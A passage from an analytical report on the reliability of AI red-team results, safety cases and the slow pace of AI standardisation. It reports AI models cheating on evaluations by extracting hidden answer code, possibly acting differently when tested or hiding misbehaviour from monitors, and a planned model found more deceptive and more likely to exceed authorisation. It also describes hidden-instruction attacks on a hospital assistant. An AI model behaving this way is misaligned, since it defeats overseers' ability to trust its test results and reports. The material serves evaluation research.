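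These tests had correct answers and nobody was attacking the model, so they were much easier to reproduce than a red-team exercise. Even so, the results of three expert teams in weekly contact differed by up to nine points.

The second exercise, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), was closer to red teaming. The institutes tested two models in ten languages on prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, plus 251 prompts that tried to override the model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests, and institutes with speakers of each language checked the AI judge's verdicts. The judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. They disagreed most often when a reply began with a warning and then gave harmful information,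 which the judge tended to accept.

Human markers were not a perfect yardstick either. They sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

Australia and Japan also reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests, with slightly different computing arrangements. They used the same prompts and settings as Singapore, so the reruns could not show what happens when laboratories choose their own attacks.

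In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with two AI judges. One judge disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human markers counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but the AI judges sometimes passed it. The human markers also disagreed with one another about whether some tasks were malicious, such as sending a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

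A second part of that exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute, varied the test conditions one at a time while two agents attempted hacking puzzles. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on success. Changing the agents' instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Raising the randomness setting lowered one model's success but not the other's, perhaps because the second model had further settings that limited unusual replies. Requiring every laboratory to use the same randomness setting could therefore favour some models.

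Results on the puzzles also depend heavily on how many times each one is attempted. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one agent solved 45 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and the other agent did so on 39. A laboratory that tested the first agent only once could have recorded either success or failure on more than half the tasks.

### The network's best-practice document

In July 2026 the network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first joint guidance. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes the intended readers as outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*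 (2026) lists comparability between evaluations among its aims.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of what a model can do. It excludes red-team testing, including the parts that can be automated, and leaves the interpretation of results for later. Several of its recommendations would still help red teams.

Scoring should be considered separately from the production of replies. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and the same judge, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the judges rather than the models. Whether they should also use identical prompts depends on the purpose. If they want to know how two models respond to the same words, the prompts have to match. If they want to know the most each model can do, identical prompts may be unfair, since wording that suits one model may confuse the other. A red team faces the same choice.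 Giving two assistants the same 500 attacks treats them equally, but a real attacker would adapt to each one.

A team that adapts its attack by rewriting prompts until they work, and then reports the success rate on those same prompts, will exaggerate how well the attack works. NAAIMES advises evaluators to use a few items for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final result. These shares are a rule of thumb, and the number of items matters more than the percentage.

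The network also wants evaluators to state whether the model's safeguards were on and which company ran the model, because providers may run the same model at different levels of quality. Evaluators should run several trials per item, explain how they combined the results, and check AI judges against people on a representative sample. The network doesn't say how many trials are enough, only that evaluators should balance the number against their budget and record it. For the number of test items, it recommends a statistical calculation where possible.

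### What the American drafts and statistics add

The network built its guidance on a voluntary NIST draft, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened the draft for comment from January to March 2026, describes its three parts, on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The last part covers topics that the network left out. The draft concerns benchmarks, so it does not cover red teaming either. Researchers at Princeton University, who had run more than 500 benchmark tests on 14 models, replied that accuracy is necessary but insufficient and asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective.

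NIST's AI 800-3, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score a model would get on the wider population of similar questions. NIST staff analysed results from 22 models and found that some pairs of models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

For example, suppose a team testing the hospital's assistant tries 200 hidden instructions many times each and finds that 20 always work and 180 never do. The success rate on those 200 instructions is 10 per cent, and further tries will not change it. But if the 200 are a random sample of the instructions an attacker might write, the rate for all such instructions could plausibly lie between about 6 and 14 per cent. To halve that range, the team would need a random sample of 800 instructions.

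NIST also recommends a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between tries at the same question. The tested models averaged about 83 per cent on both a set of table puzzles and a set of logical fallacy puzzles. They tended to get each table puzzle consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to the same fallacy puzzle varied more. In red teaming, two assistants that differed in this way could resist single attacks equally often, but the less consistent one would do much worse against an attacker who kept trying.

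This method only partly applies to red teaming. Examiners can describe the population their questions come from, but attackers invent new kinds of attack, and nobody can draw a random sample from attacks that don't exist yet. A team can still say which kinds of attack its figure covers, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend when they ask researchers to define the attacker and the range of harmful requests in advance.

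### What a procedure without numbers could fix

The ISO/IEC proposal for Part 8 is meant to make results comparable but leaves quantities such as the number of prompts to the user. The table gives a judgement of how far such a document could make results comparable.

| Source of difference | What the procedure could demand | What would still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per prompt | The result of every try, and the rule for combining them | The number each team chooses |
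| Prompts | How the team chose them, and a check that each is really harmful | The prompts themselves |
| Definition of harm | A written definition with borderline examples | Where each team draws the line |
| Judge | Error rates for each system, checked against people | Disagreement among the people |
| System settings | Version, provider, randomness and safeguards | Any setting the customer doesn't specify |
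| Tester effort | Hours, cost, tools and access | Skill and ideas |

A shared procedure would mostly make differences visible without removing them, but that is still very useful. Because the institutes had kept their code and transcripts, they closed the gap on the maths problems and could explain the gap on the reading test. If the two teams testing the hospital's assistant recorded every try, a reader could calculate a single-try rate for both and see that the rates agreed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that it is often impossible to repair a comparison afterwards without such records, which is partly why they had to run their own experiments.

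This would work only if the procedure had firm reporting requirements. If a document only recommends that teams report the number of tries, the supplier with the most flattering figure has the least reason to follow the recommendation. Requiring teams to report the single-try rate beside any other rate would fit the approach of Part 8, because it would set no limit on failures and no minimum number of tries.

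Full disclosure would let other people copy the attacks and let developers train their models on the exact prompts. The Canadian institute, in a piece that UK AISI summarises, favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold details of successful attacks. Buyers could then compare methods but would have to trust that the undisclosed prompts were equally hard.

A central tester could avoid this difficulty. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, NIST tests different companies' models on the same hidden datasets with the same metrics. Comparisons within such a programme are fairly reliable because one organisation does the measuring. The programme doesn't show whether two laboratories following the same document would get similar results, and most buyers will be comparing results from different laboratories.

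### A trial between laboratories

None of the three joint exercises asked laboratories to attack the same system independently, with their own prompts. A trial that did could use 12 laboratories and four versions of the hospital's assistant: one with its filter on, one with the filter off, one with a different underlying model, and a disguised duplicate of one of the others. Six laboratories, chosen at random, would follow the draft standard, and the other six would work as they normally do. All would have the same access and the same ten days. Afterwards, all 12 would run the same set of attacks, with a fixed number of tries and the same judge. People who didn't know which laboratory had produced each reply would mark a sample of the replies.

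The duplicate would show how much a laboratory's results vary when nothing has changed. If the six laboratories with the standard agreed more closely than the other six, the procedure would have helped. If the results agreed only on the common set of attacks, the agreement would be due to the fixed prompts and numbers, and a standard without them would not be enough. With six laboratories in each group, the trial could detect only a large effect. For any one version of the assistant, the spread among laboratories using the standard would have to be less than half the spread among the others to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

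A hospital could use the size of the spread to interpret its suppliers' reports. Suppose that different laboratories tested the two suppliers' assistants and reported the success rates of 3 and 12 per cent. If laboratories testing the same system typically differ from their average by 4 percentage points (one standard deviation), two of them could easily report rates 11 points apart even with no difference between the products, and the hospital should ignore the 9-point gap. If they typically differ by 2 points, the choice of laboratory would be unlikely to explain the gap, and the hospital could reasonably prefer the assistant with the lower rate.

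## What a passed red-team test can show about safety

A supplier may tell the hospital that its testers attacked the summarising assistant 300 times and that no attack worked. This result is harder to interpret than an attack success rate of 3 per cent, though it sounds better. The hospital needs to know how often the assistant could fail and still withstand all 300 attacks.

### The limit that a clean record sets

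The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance of failure in the next. It also assumes that they are representative, meaning that they resemble the assistant's uses after launch. If the assistant fails in a share p of all uses, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n, the same expression as for repeated attempts at one attack.

The hospital can then look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

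(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When the failure rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, where n is the number of trials. At any higher rate, n trials without a failure would occur less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is 1 per cent. An assistant that failed at that rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses.

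The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can't tell whether the assistant never fails or fails half a per cent of the time. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that even 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which does not establish the failure rate. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

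Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. Drug companies apply it to side effects that did not occur in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. Doctors reviewing such trials should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* puts that question first. The same question applies to red teams, because finding no failures means little if the AI judge misses half the harmful replies.

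### How far a clean result should change an opinion

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a buyer's view of a system. If one system fails on 1 per cent of prompts and another on 0.5 per cent, the worse one is about 7 per cent as likely as the better one to get through 520 prompts without a failure. A buyer who thought a system equally likely to be either one should, after it passes all 520, put the chance that it is the worse one at about 7 per cent.

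If the failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same clean result barely distinguishes the two systems. The worse system is 77 per cent as likely as the better one to produce it, so the buyer should still put the chance that it has the worse system at about 44 per cent.

The table, drawn from Kaur's figures, gives the chance that a system with a known failure rate passes with no failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100.

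| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 91% | 37% |

Kaur concludes that benchmarks are quite good at ruling out common failures and almost useless for rare ones. Detecting a failure rate of 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight test sets are large enough. None is large enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as a practical ceiling. If the worse of the two systems Kaur compares fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even that many clean trials can't halve the odds that it is the one being tested. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is this rare, because nobody has measured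 it well.

Kaur also argues that zero failures can be stronger evidence than one failure. This is true but less surprising than it sounds, because the worse system, with a failure rate of 1 per cent, should fail about five times in 520 prompts. One failure is therefore also evidence that the tested system is the better one, though slightly weaker.

The 3/n limit is too optimistic when many prompts are variations on the same idea. If a team writes 30 attacks and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 prompts but fewer than 300 independent trials. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per attack and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With ρ at 0.1, the 300 prompts count as about 158 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. Kaur warns that this method is rough and recommends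 a statistical model of the dependence for a published figure.

Testers can also learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each attack was to succeed. An attack that produced a refusal may still have had a 1 in 500 chance of producing something harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each of several hundred requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten. But across all their tests of the single most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover an attacker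 who changes tactics.

### Why attackers break the assumptions

Both assumptions are reasonable for accidents. The hospital could draw 300 referral letters at random from last year's post, and next year's letters would probably be much the same.

The hospital can learn very little about the share of attacks that will succeed from the share of wordings that work, because an attacker doesn't choose letters at random. Suppose there are a million ways to word a hidden instruction, and 100 of them always work. A team that tries 300 at random has only a 3 per cent chance of finding one of the 100. If it finds none, it can correctly report that fewer than 1 per cent of wordings work. But an attacker who discovers a single working instruction can put it in every letter, and every letter will succeed.

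Attackers also read the replies. In the hospital's test, the tester who thought of the heading "Correction" had first studied failed attempts, and a patient attacker would too. Each attempt then depends on the ones before it, and the chance of success may rise as the attacker learns.

Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of attack prompts with 9,089 real user requests to test how closely benchmarks resemble ordinary use. The attack prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. That isn't necessarily a fault, since attack prompts should look unusual. The benchmarks should instead be compared with prompts from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

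### Counting campaigns instead of prompts

Kaur's solution is to count all of an expert's prompts as one trial if each is based on the last reply, even if there are 100 of them. A second trial begins when another tester starts afresh without knowing what the first one tried. A supplier that advertises "10,000 adaptive attacks" may have run three trials by this count, if the attacks came from three testers working independently.

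One campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers would probably have found any weakness that existed. To measure how likely they are to find one, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. The hospital's technicians could plant a different flaw in each of ten copies of the assistant, mix them with ten sound copies, and give all 20 to a red team that doesn't know which are which. If the team breaks nine of the flawed copies and wrongly reports a serious flaw in one of the sound ones, a clean report is nine times as likely for a sound copy as for a flawed one. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

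A red team's high success rate against flawed systems is not enough to make its clean reports informative. If the team breaks 90 per cent of flawed systems and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, few systems of either kind pass, so a clean report does little to distinguish them. Developers often build models that could serve as controls, but according to Kaur almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.

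A team that finds nine of ten planted flaws could plausibly have a true detection rate as low as 55 per cent, because ten is a small sample. At that rate, a clean report would only roughly halve the odds of a flaw. The technicians can also plant only the kinds of flaw they know about.

A successful attack also does not show how often the failure occurs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) distinguishes finding an input that causes a failure from establishing the failure's frequency. The hospital needs the input to repair the assistant and the frequency to decide how urgent the repair is.

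What a passed test shows about an agent also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses evaluations that split a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure, into steps and start the agent from a prepared position at each step. In the paper's example, the agent fails all ten tries at each of four steps. If every failure in real use sent the agent back to the beginning, these results would put its chance of finishing the task below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent kept its progress, they would do so for only ten attempts.

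Both figures depend on the agent never doing better in real use than from the prepared positions, and the test can't show whether this is true.

### The elicitation problem

Elicitation means using better prompts, more tools or extra training to bring out what a model can do. A developer's evaluation gives a lower limit on a model's abilities, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) puts it, because someone with better software, more computing power or different ideas may get more out of the same model. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model that omits how the testers elicited its abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

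A clean red-team result from an afternoon of basic prompts means much less than one from two months of attacks by specialists who could switch off each safeguard in turn. A developer can report which kind of test it ran. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot restrict them after release.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a result can depend on the testers' decisions. METR (2026) estimates the length of the software tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. This model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded those attempts.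 METR considered none of these figures robust.

### Models that behave differently when tested, and tests that go out of date

Better elicitation may not help if a model can recognise a test, because the model could give the same answers as one that lacks the ability being tested. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) therefore concludes that behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates.

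METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating reassuring in one respect, since OpenAI had detected and reported bad behaviour and would probably notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It says that a traditional test before release can't settle whether they have. Requiring models to show no bad behaviour in testing could therefore backfire if developers trained them on the tests until the bad behaviour was no longer visible.

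Test results don't always overstate how safely a model behaves in real use. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports OpenAI research in which models that reasoned more about being evaluated heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. Because tests can err in either direction, a developer needs evidence from real use as well.

A clean result also goes out of date. If the supplier replaces the model or lets the assistant send messages, the 3/n limit no longer applies. Rerunning the stored attacks is a sensible start but only shows whether old weaknesses have returned. Even if nothing in the system changes, attackers will learn tricks the red team didn't know.

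### The audit gap

Laws and guidelines may require more than tests can provide. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish claims that something is present from claims that it is absent. A test can show that a model can write malicious code, or that its bias stays within a stated limit on a stated set of questions. It can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model without one. They call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if outsiders can't reproduce it or if it goes beyond its evidence.

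To see how common the problem is, they examined 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. For each, they assessed what access the accepted evidence seems to require, from questioning the model to inspecting its weights and training data. They compared this with the access independent testers normally get and called the difference the "audit gap". They rated three red, meaning testers lack the necessary access: the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. They rated sixteen amber, meaning special access arrangements could partly close the gap. Singapore's AI Verify did best, with a mixed green and amber rating, because it mostly limits itself to claims that tests can support. They left a UN resolution unrated.

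The inventory is weaker evidence than it looks. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original texts, and the ratings depend on what they think each law implies. They rate SB 53 red because they believe it requires developers to know that their models lack dangerous tendencies, which goes beyond the law's requirement that developers publish a framework and follow it. They also overlook the law's civil penalties. But their argument about absence claims doesn't depend on the inventory, and it is hard to fault.

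Access has also improved since 2024 and 2025, the period used for the ratings. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models during training.

This is close to the remedy that Seth and Sankarapu propose. They would keep behavioural tests and add three kinds of internal evidence:

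- a linear probe, a simple program that tries to detect a property such as deception from a model's internal values;
- activation patching, in which researchers replace some of those values and observe whether the behaviour changes;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

Under one proposal, an independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and the verifier would publish the result even if it was bad. Its proponents think outsiders could do much of this now for medium-sized models, but not yet for the largest. They also accept that a developer could train a model to look good on a probe, so the method might replace one kind of fragile assurance with another.

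### Red teaming as part of a safety case

The best reply to these criticisms is that red teaming's first job is to find faults while someone can still repair them, and that it was never meant to prove safety. In autumn 2026, OpenAI found in internal tests that a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what the user had authorised. OpenAI cancelled the release, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

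A clean result can then serve as one piece of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The developer identifies what could cause harm and judges how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then removes the danger or, if that isn't possible, reduces it. Someone with the authority to do so accepts the remaining risk, and the developer keeps the case up to date until the system goes out of use.

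Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test how bird strikes affect an engine, but the engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the test is one step in the argument for its safety. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI for concentrating on the moment of release and arguing, in effect, that the developer looked for problems and found none. A bad safety case becomes "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

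For the hospital, the claim might be that hidden text in an outside letter will not lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient. The strongest evidence could come from the design. If the assistant copies allergies from a protected field in the patient's record, a letter can't remove them. The hospital could add a prescribing program that checks for allergies separately. If the assistant omits an allergy in 1 per cent of attacked letters, and the program misses 1 in 50 of the resulting prescriptions, 1 attacked letter in 5,000 leads to an unsafe prescription. This figure holds only if the two safeguards fail independently, which they won't if both rely on the same faulty record. A red team could test for this by attacking both at once.

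Developers have begun to work this way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. After the testing incidents that summer, OpenAI stopped relying only on isolated test environments and now combines several layers of protection.

One of OpenAI's outside assessors, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests and red teaming don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Only the second concerns red teaming. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the assessors will still have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised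 in September.

### What a standard for safety cases would specify

Feakins and colleagues oppose turning particular safety arguments into fixed rules, because a good argument depends on the system and its setting. But they want standards that developers can build on, and they point to ISO 26262, which sets safety levels for the electronics in cars. They find nothing equivalent for frontier AI. A standard could leave the argument to the developer and specify what every safety case must contain.

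| Part of the case | What a standard could require | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The version, setting, users and harm covered | Omitted allergies in summaries for doctors |
| Hazards | A list, with reasons for leaving anything out | Hidden text, mixed-up files, illegible notes |
| Red-team evidence | What counted as a trial, the number of trials and failures, tools, time, and the detection rate on planted flaws | Three campaigns and 20 control copies |
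| Other safeguards | Evidence for each, and a test of whether they fail together | Protected allergy field, prescribing program |
| Remaining risk | Its estimated size, and who accepted it | Head of clinical safety |
| Changes | Events that reopen the case | New model, new tool, serious incident |
| Outside review | What the reviewer could and couldn't inspect | Test logs but not the model's weights |

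The third row would change current practice the most. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm. Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model shows why it matters whether prompts or replies are counted. It gives four bad results among 328 prompts, but the testers had collected five replies to each prompt. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that caused trouble but not the share of replies that were harmful, which matters because users receive individual replies.

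The standard would also have to specify which attacks to test. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the whole product against clear safety specifications and choosing attacks that real attackers would use. That would keep a team from filling its report with 10,000 failed attempts at an attack nobody would use.

For the last row, a committee could borrow graded levels from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which describe what an audit can and can't detect. Some audits catch carelessness and selective reporting but miss long-running concealment, and even those rated "high assurance" can miss extremely sophisticated deception.

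### What would justify a pass mark

For ordinary errors, the hospital can work out how many trials it needs from the harm it will accept. Suppose the assistant summarises 5,000 files a year that mention a serious allergy, the prescribing program catches nine out of ten omissions, and the hospital will accept at most one uncaught omission a year. The assistant may then omit the allergy from ten of the 5,000 files, or 0.2 per cent. By the rule of three, 1,500 trials without an omission, on randomly chosen files, would support that limit.

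However, requiring no failures in 1,500 trials would often reject good products. An assistant that fails only 0.05 per cent of the time, a quarter of the 0.2 per cent limit, would still have a 53 per cent chance of failing the test. With 5,000 trials and up to four failures allowed, the same assistant would pass 89 per cent of the time, while one exactly at the limit would pass about 3 per cent of the time. The hospital should therefore choose the number of trials and the number of permitted failures together.

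This method doesn't work for deliberate attacks, because the hospital can't sample them at random. Kaur ties the amount of evidence needed to how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and opinion about the system is evenly divided, the evidence must reduce the odds of a serious flaw to 1 to 100. Each clean campaign by the red team that broke nine of the ten flawed copies would divide the odds by nine, so three would be enough. If the team's true detection rate were 55 per cent, the hospital would need seven. The campaigns must also be independent, because three teams that learned from the same handbook may all overlook the same attack. If a serious attack succeeds in any campaign, the hospital should repair the system and restart the count.

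No number of clean red-team campaigns would justify a pass mark for a hidden objective or for a catastrophe that might happen once in many millions of uses. For these risks, a regulator would have to judge the whole safety case, including the design, the monitoring and any available internal evidence.

The best justification for a pass mark would be evidence that it predicts harm. Kaur compares this with medicine, where researchers may use a substitute measurement, such as blood pressure, only if it predicts the outcome patients care about. For AI, researchers would need test results and incident records from many products in similar use, to check whether the products that passed caused fewer incidents. Hospitals could start sooner by sharing every attack that the red team missed and that later succeeded in use, so that the same flaw could be planted for the next team to find.

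## Can standards committees work fast enough and represent those affected?

A rule requiring red teams to report their single-try success rates would help a hospital only if a committee finished it while testers could still use it, and patients could reasonably ask who wrote it. The best evidence on both speed and representation comes from the standards for the EU's AI Act. Those standards are late, and the European Ombudsman spent more than a year examining how the Commission supervises JTC 21, the committee that writes them.

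### From request to first standard

The Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The first deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. In June 2025 the Commission moved the deadline to August, and the committee missed that too. CEN-CENELEC had already told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would run into 2026, so the August deadline was never realistic.

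The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. A working group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is produced for people outside the committee. The public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, ran until 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that suppliers who follow the standard are now presumed to conform with the Act's quality management rules.

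The process took almost 41 months. The committee took 29 months to produce a text for public comment, comments and approval took another nine, and the Commission cited the standard three months later. Shortening the votes would therefore have saved little time.

The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect six days earlier. It gave suppliers of systems such as job-application software 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, and postponed the date for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, the reasons were late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities.

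The delay will have effects after 2027 because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its supplier significantly changes its design. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design for years without meeting the new requirements, leaving rejected applicants without the protection they would have had under the original timetable.

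ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards. A committee's delay could then have postponed the law again, up to a final limit, so companies that wanted more time would have had a reason to send experts to argue over every clause. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

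### Why the drafting was slow

The Commission blamed a shortage of technical expertise. In slides for the Council of the EU, the standards bodies mentioned the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

*Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) reports that JTC 21 had more than 140 experts and more than 40 separate work items, or three or four experts per item if each worked on only one. The paper also notes that standards experts usually choose their own subjects and pace, whereas the Commission's request came with a list of subjects and a deadline.

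Adopting an international standard would have been quicker, but the European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and rejected it for the EU AI Act's quality management rules. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A supplier could manage the risk to itself well by buying insurance against lawsuits, which does nothing for the person harmed.

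In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. This was 21 months after the request and two months before the first deadline, so the committee could hardly have fixed them in time.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts that passed their public enquiry to be published without a final vote. They also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of its active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive these texts "for information and final comments". CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the target for the whole set.

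Several project leaders argued in a letter, described in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), that handing drafts to hand-picked experts broke the bodies' own rules and the basic principles of standardisation. CEN and CENELEC answered that the departure from normal practice was "exceptional" and meant to ensure delivery on time. The committee's chair then drew up a plan to take the objections into account. Drafting sped up over the winter, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but by late October 2026 EN 18286 was still the only standard cited. Its working group had already agreed on it when the boards met, so its citation does not show that the small drafting groups worked.

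### How other documents compare

The table compares this with other documents on AI testing and security.

| Document | Starting point | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Commission's request, May 2023 | July 2026 | About 38 months |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, overview of AI testing | A proposal from ETRI | November 2025 | More than five years |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, red teaming | Registration, April 2025 | Unfinished | 20 months so far |
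| ETSI EN 304 223, AI security | The British government's code, January 2025 | January 2026 | About 12 months |
| NAAIMES guide to automated evaluation | NIST's draft, January 2026 | July 2026 | About six months |

The ISO/IEC documents can also stall late in the process. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter listed Part 3 of the testing series, on verification and validation, as close to publication, and it was still at that stage in mid-2026.

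AI changes considerably in such periods. When the Commission sent its request, ChatGPT was less than six months old. The government institutes that test models together began with school maths problems in late 2024 and had moved on to agents by July 2025. A committee that started writing a test method for chatbots during the first exercise would have had a draft at best by the time the institutes moved on to agents.

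Rapid change matters less for some parts of a standard than for others. The calculation that 300 trials without a failure leave a possible failure rate of up to 1 per cent will still hold in 2030. A rule that reports must identify the version tested, the number of attempts and the judge's error rates will also remain valid. But a list of attacks may be out of date before the ballot ends. Part 7 could last reasonably well if its drafters concentrated on planning and reporting and referred readers elsewhere for current attacks.

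### Four ways to go faster

One way to ease the delay is to publish a lighter document. JTC 21 is preparing a Technical Report that explains how its standards relate to one another and to the Act, partly so that companies know what to expect while they wait. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report creates no presumption of conformity, so a supplier can use it to plan but not to show an inspector that its product complies. A Technical Specification has a shorter approval route, but that does not solve slow drafting, as Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series showed.

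NIST's "zero drafts" are meant to speed up the drafting of standards. Under a pilot project that began in 2025, NIST staff collect suggestions from anyone interested, write a preliminary text and offer it to a standards body, whose members can change it as they like. The first topics included documentation of models and data, and testing of AI systems. A committee that receives a complete text can start by discussing objections to particular sentences and skip the months it might have spent agreeing on an outline.

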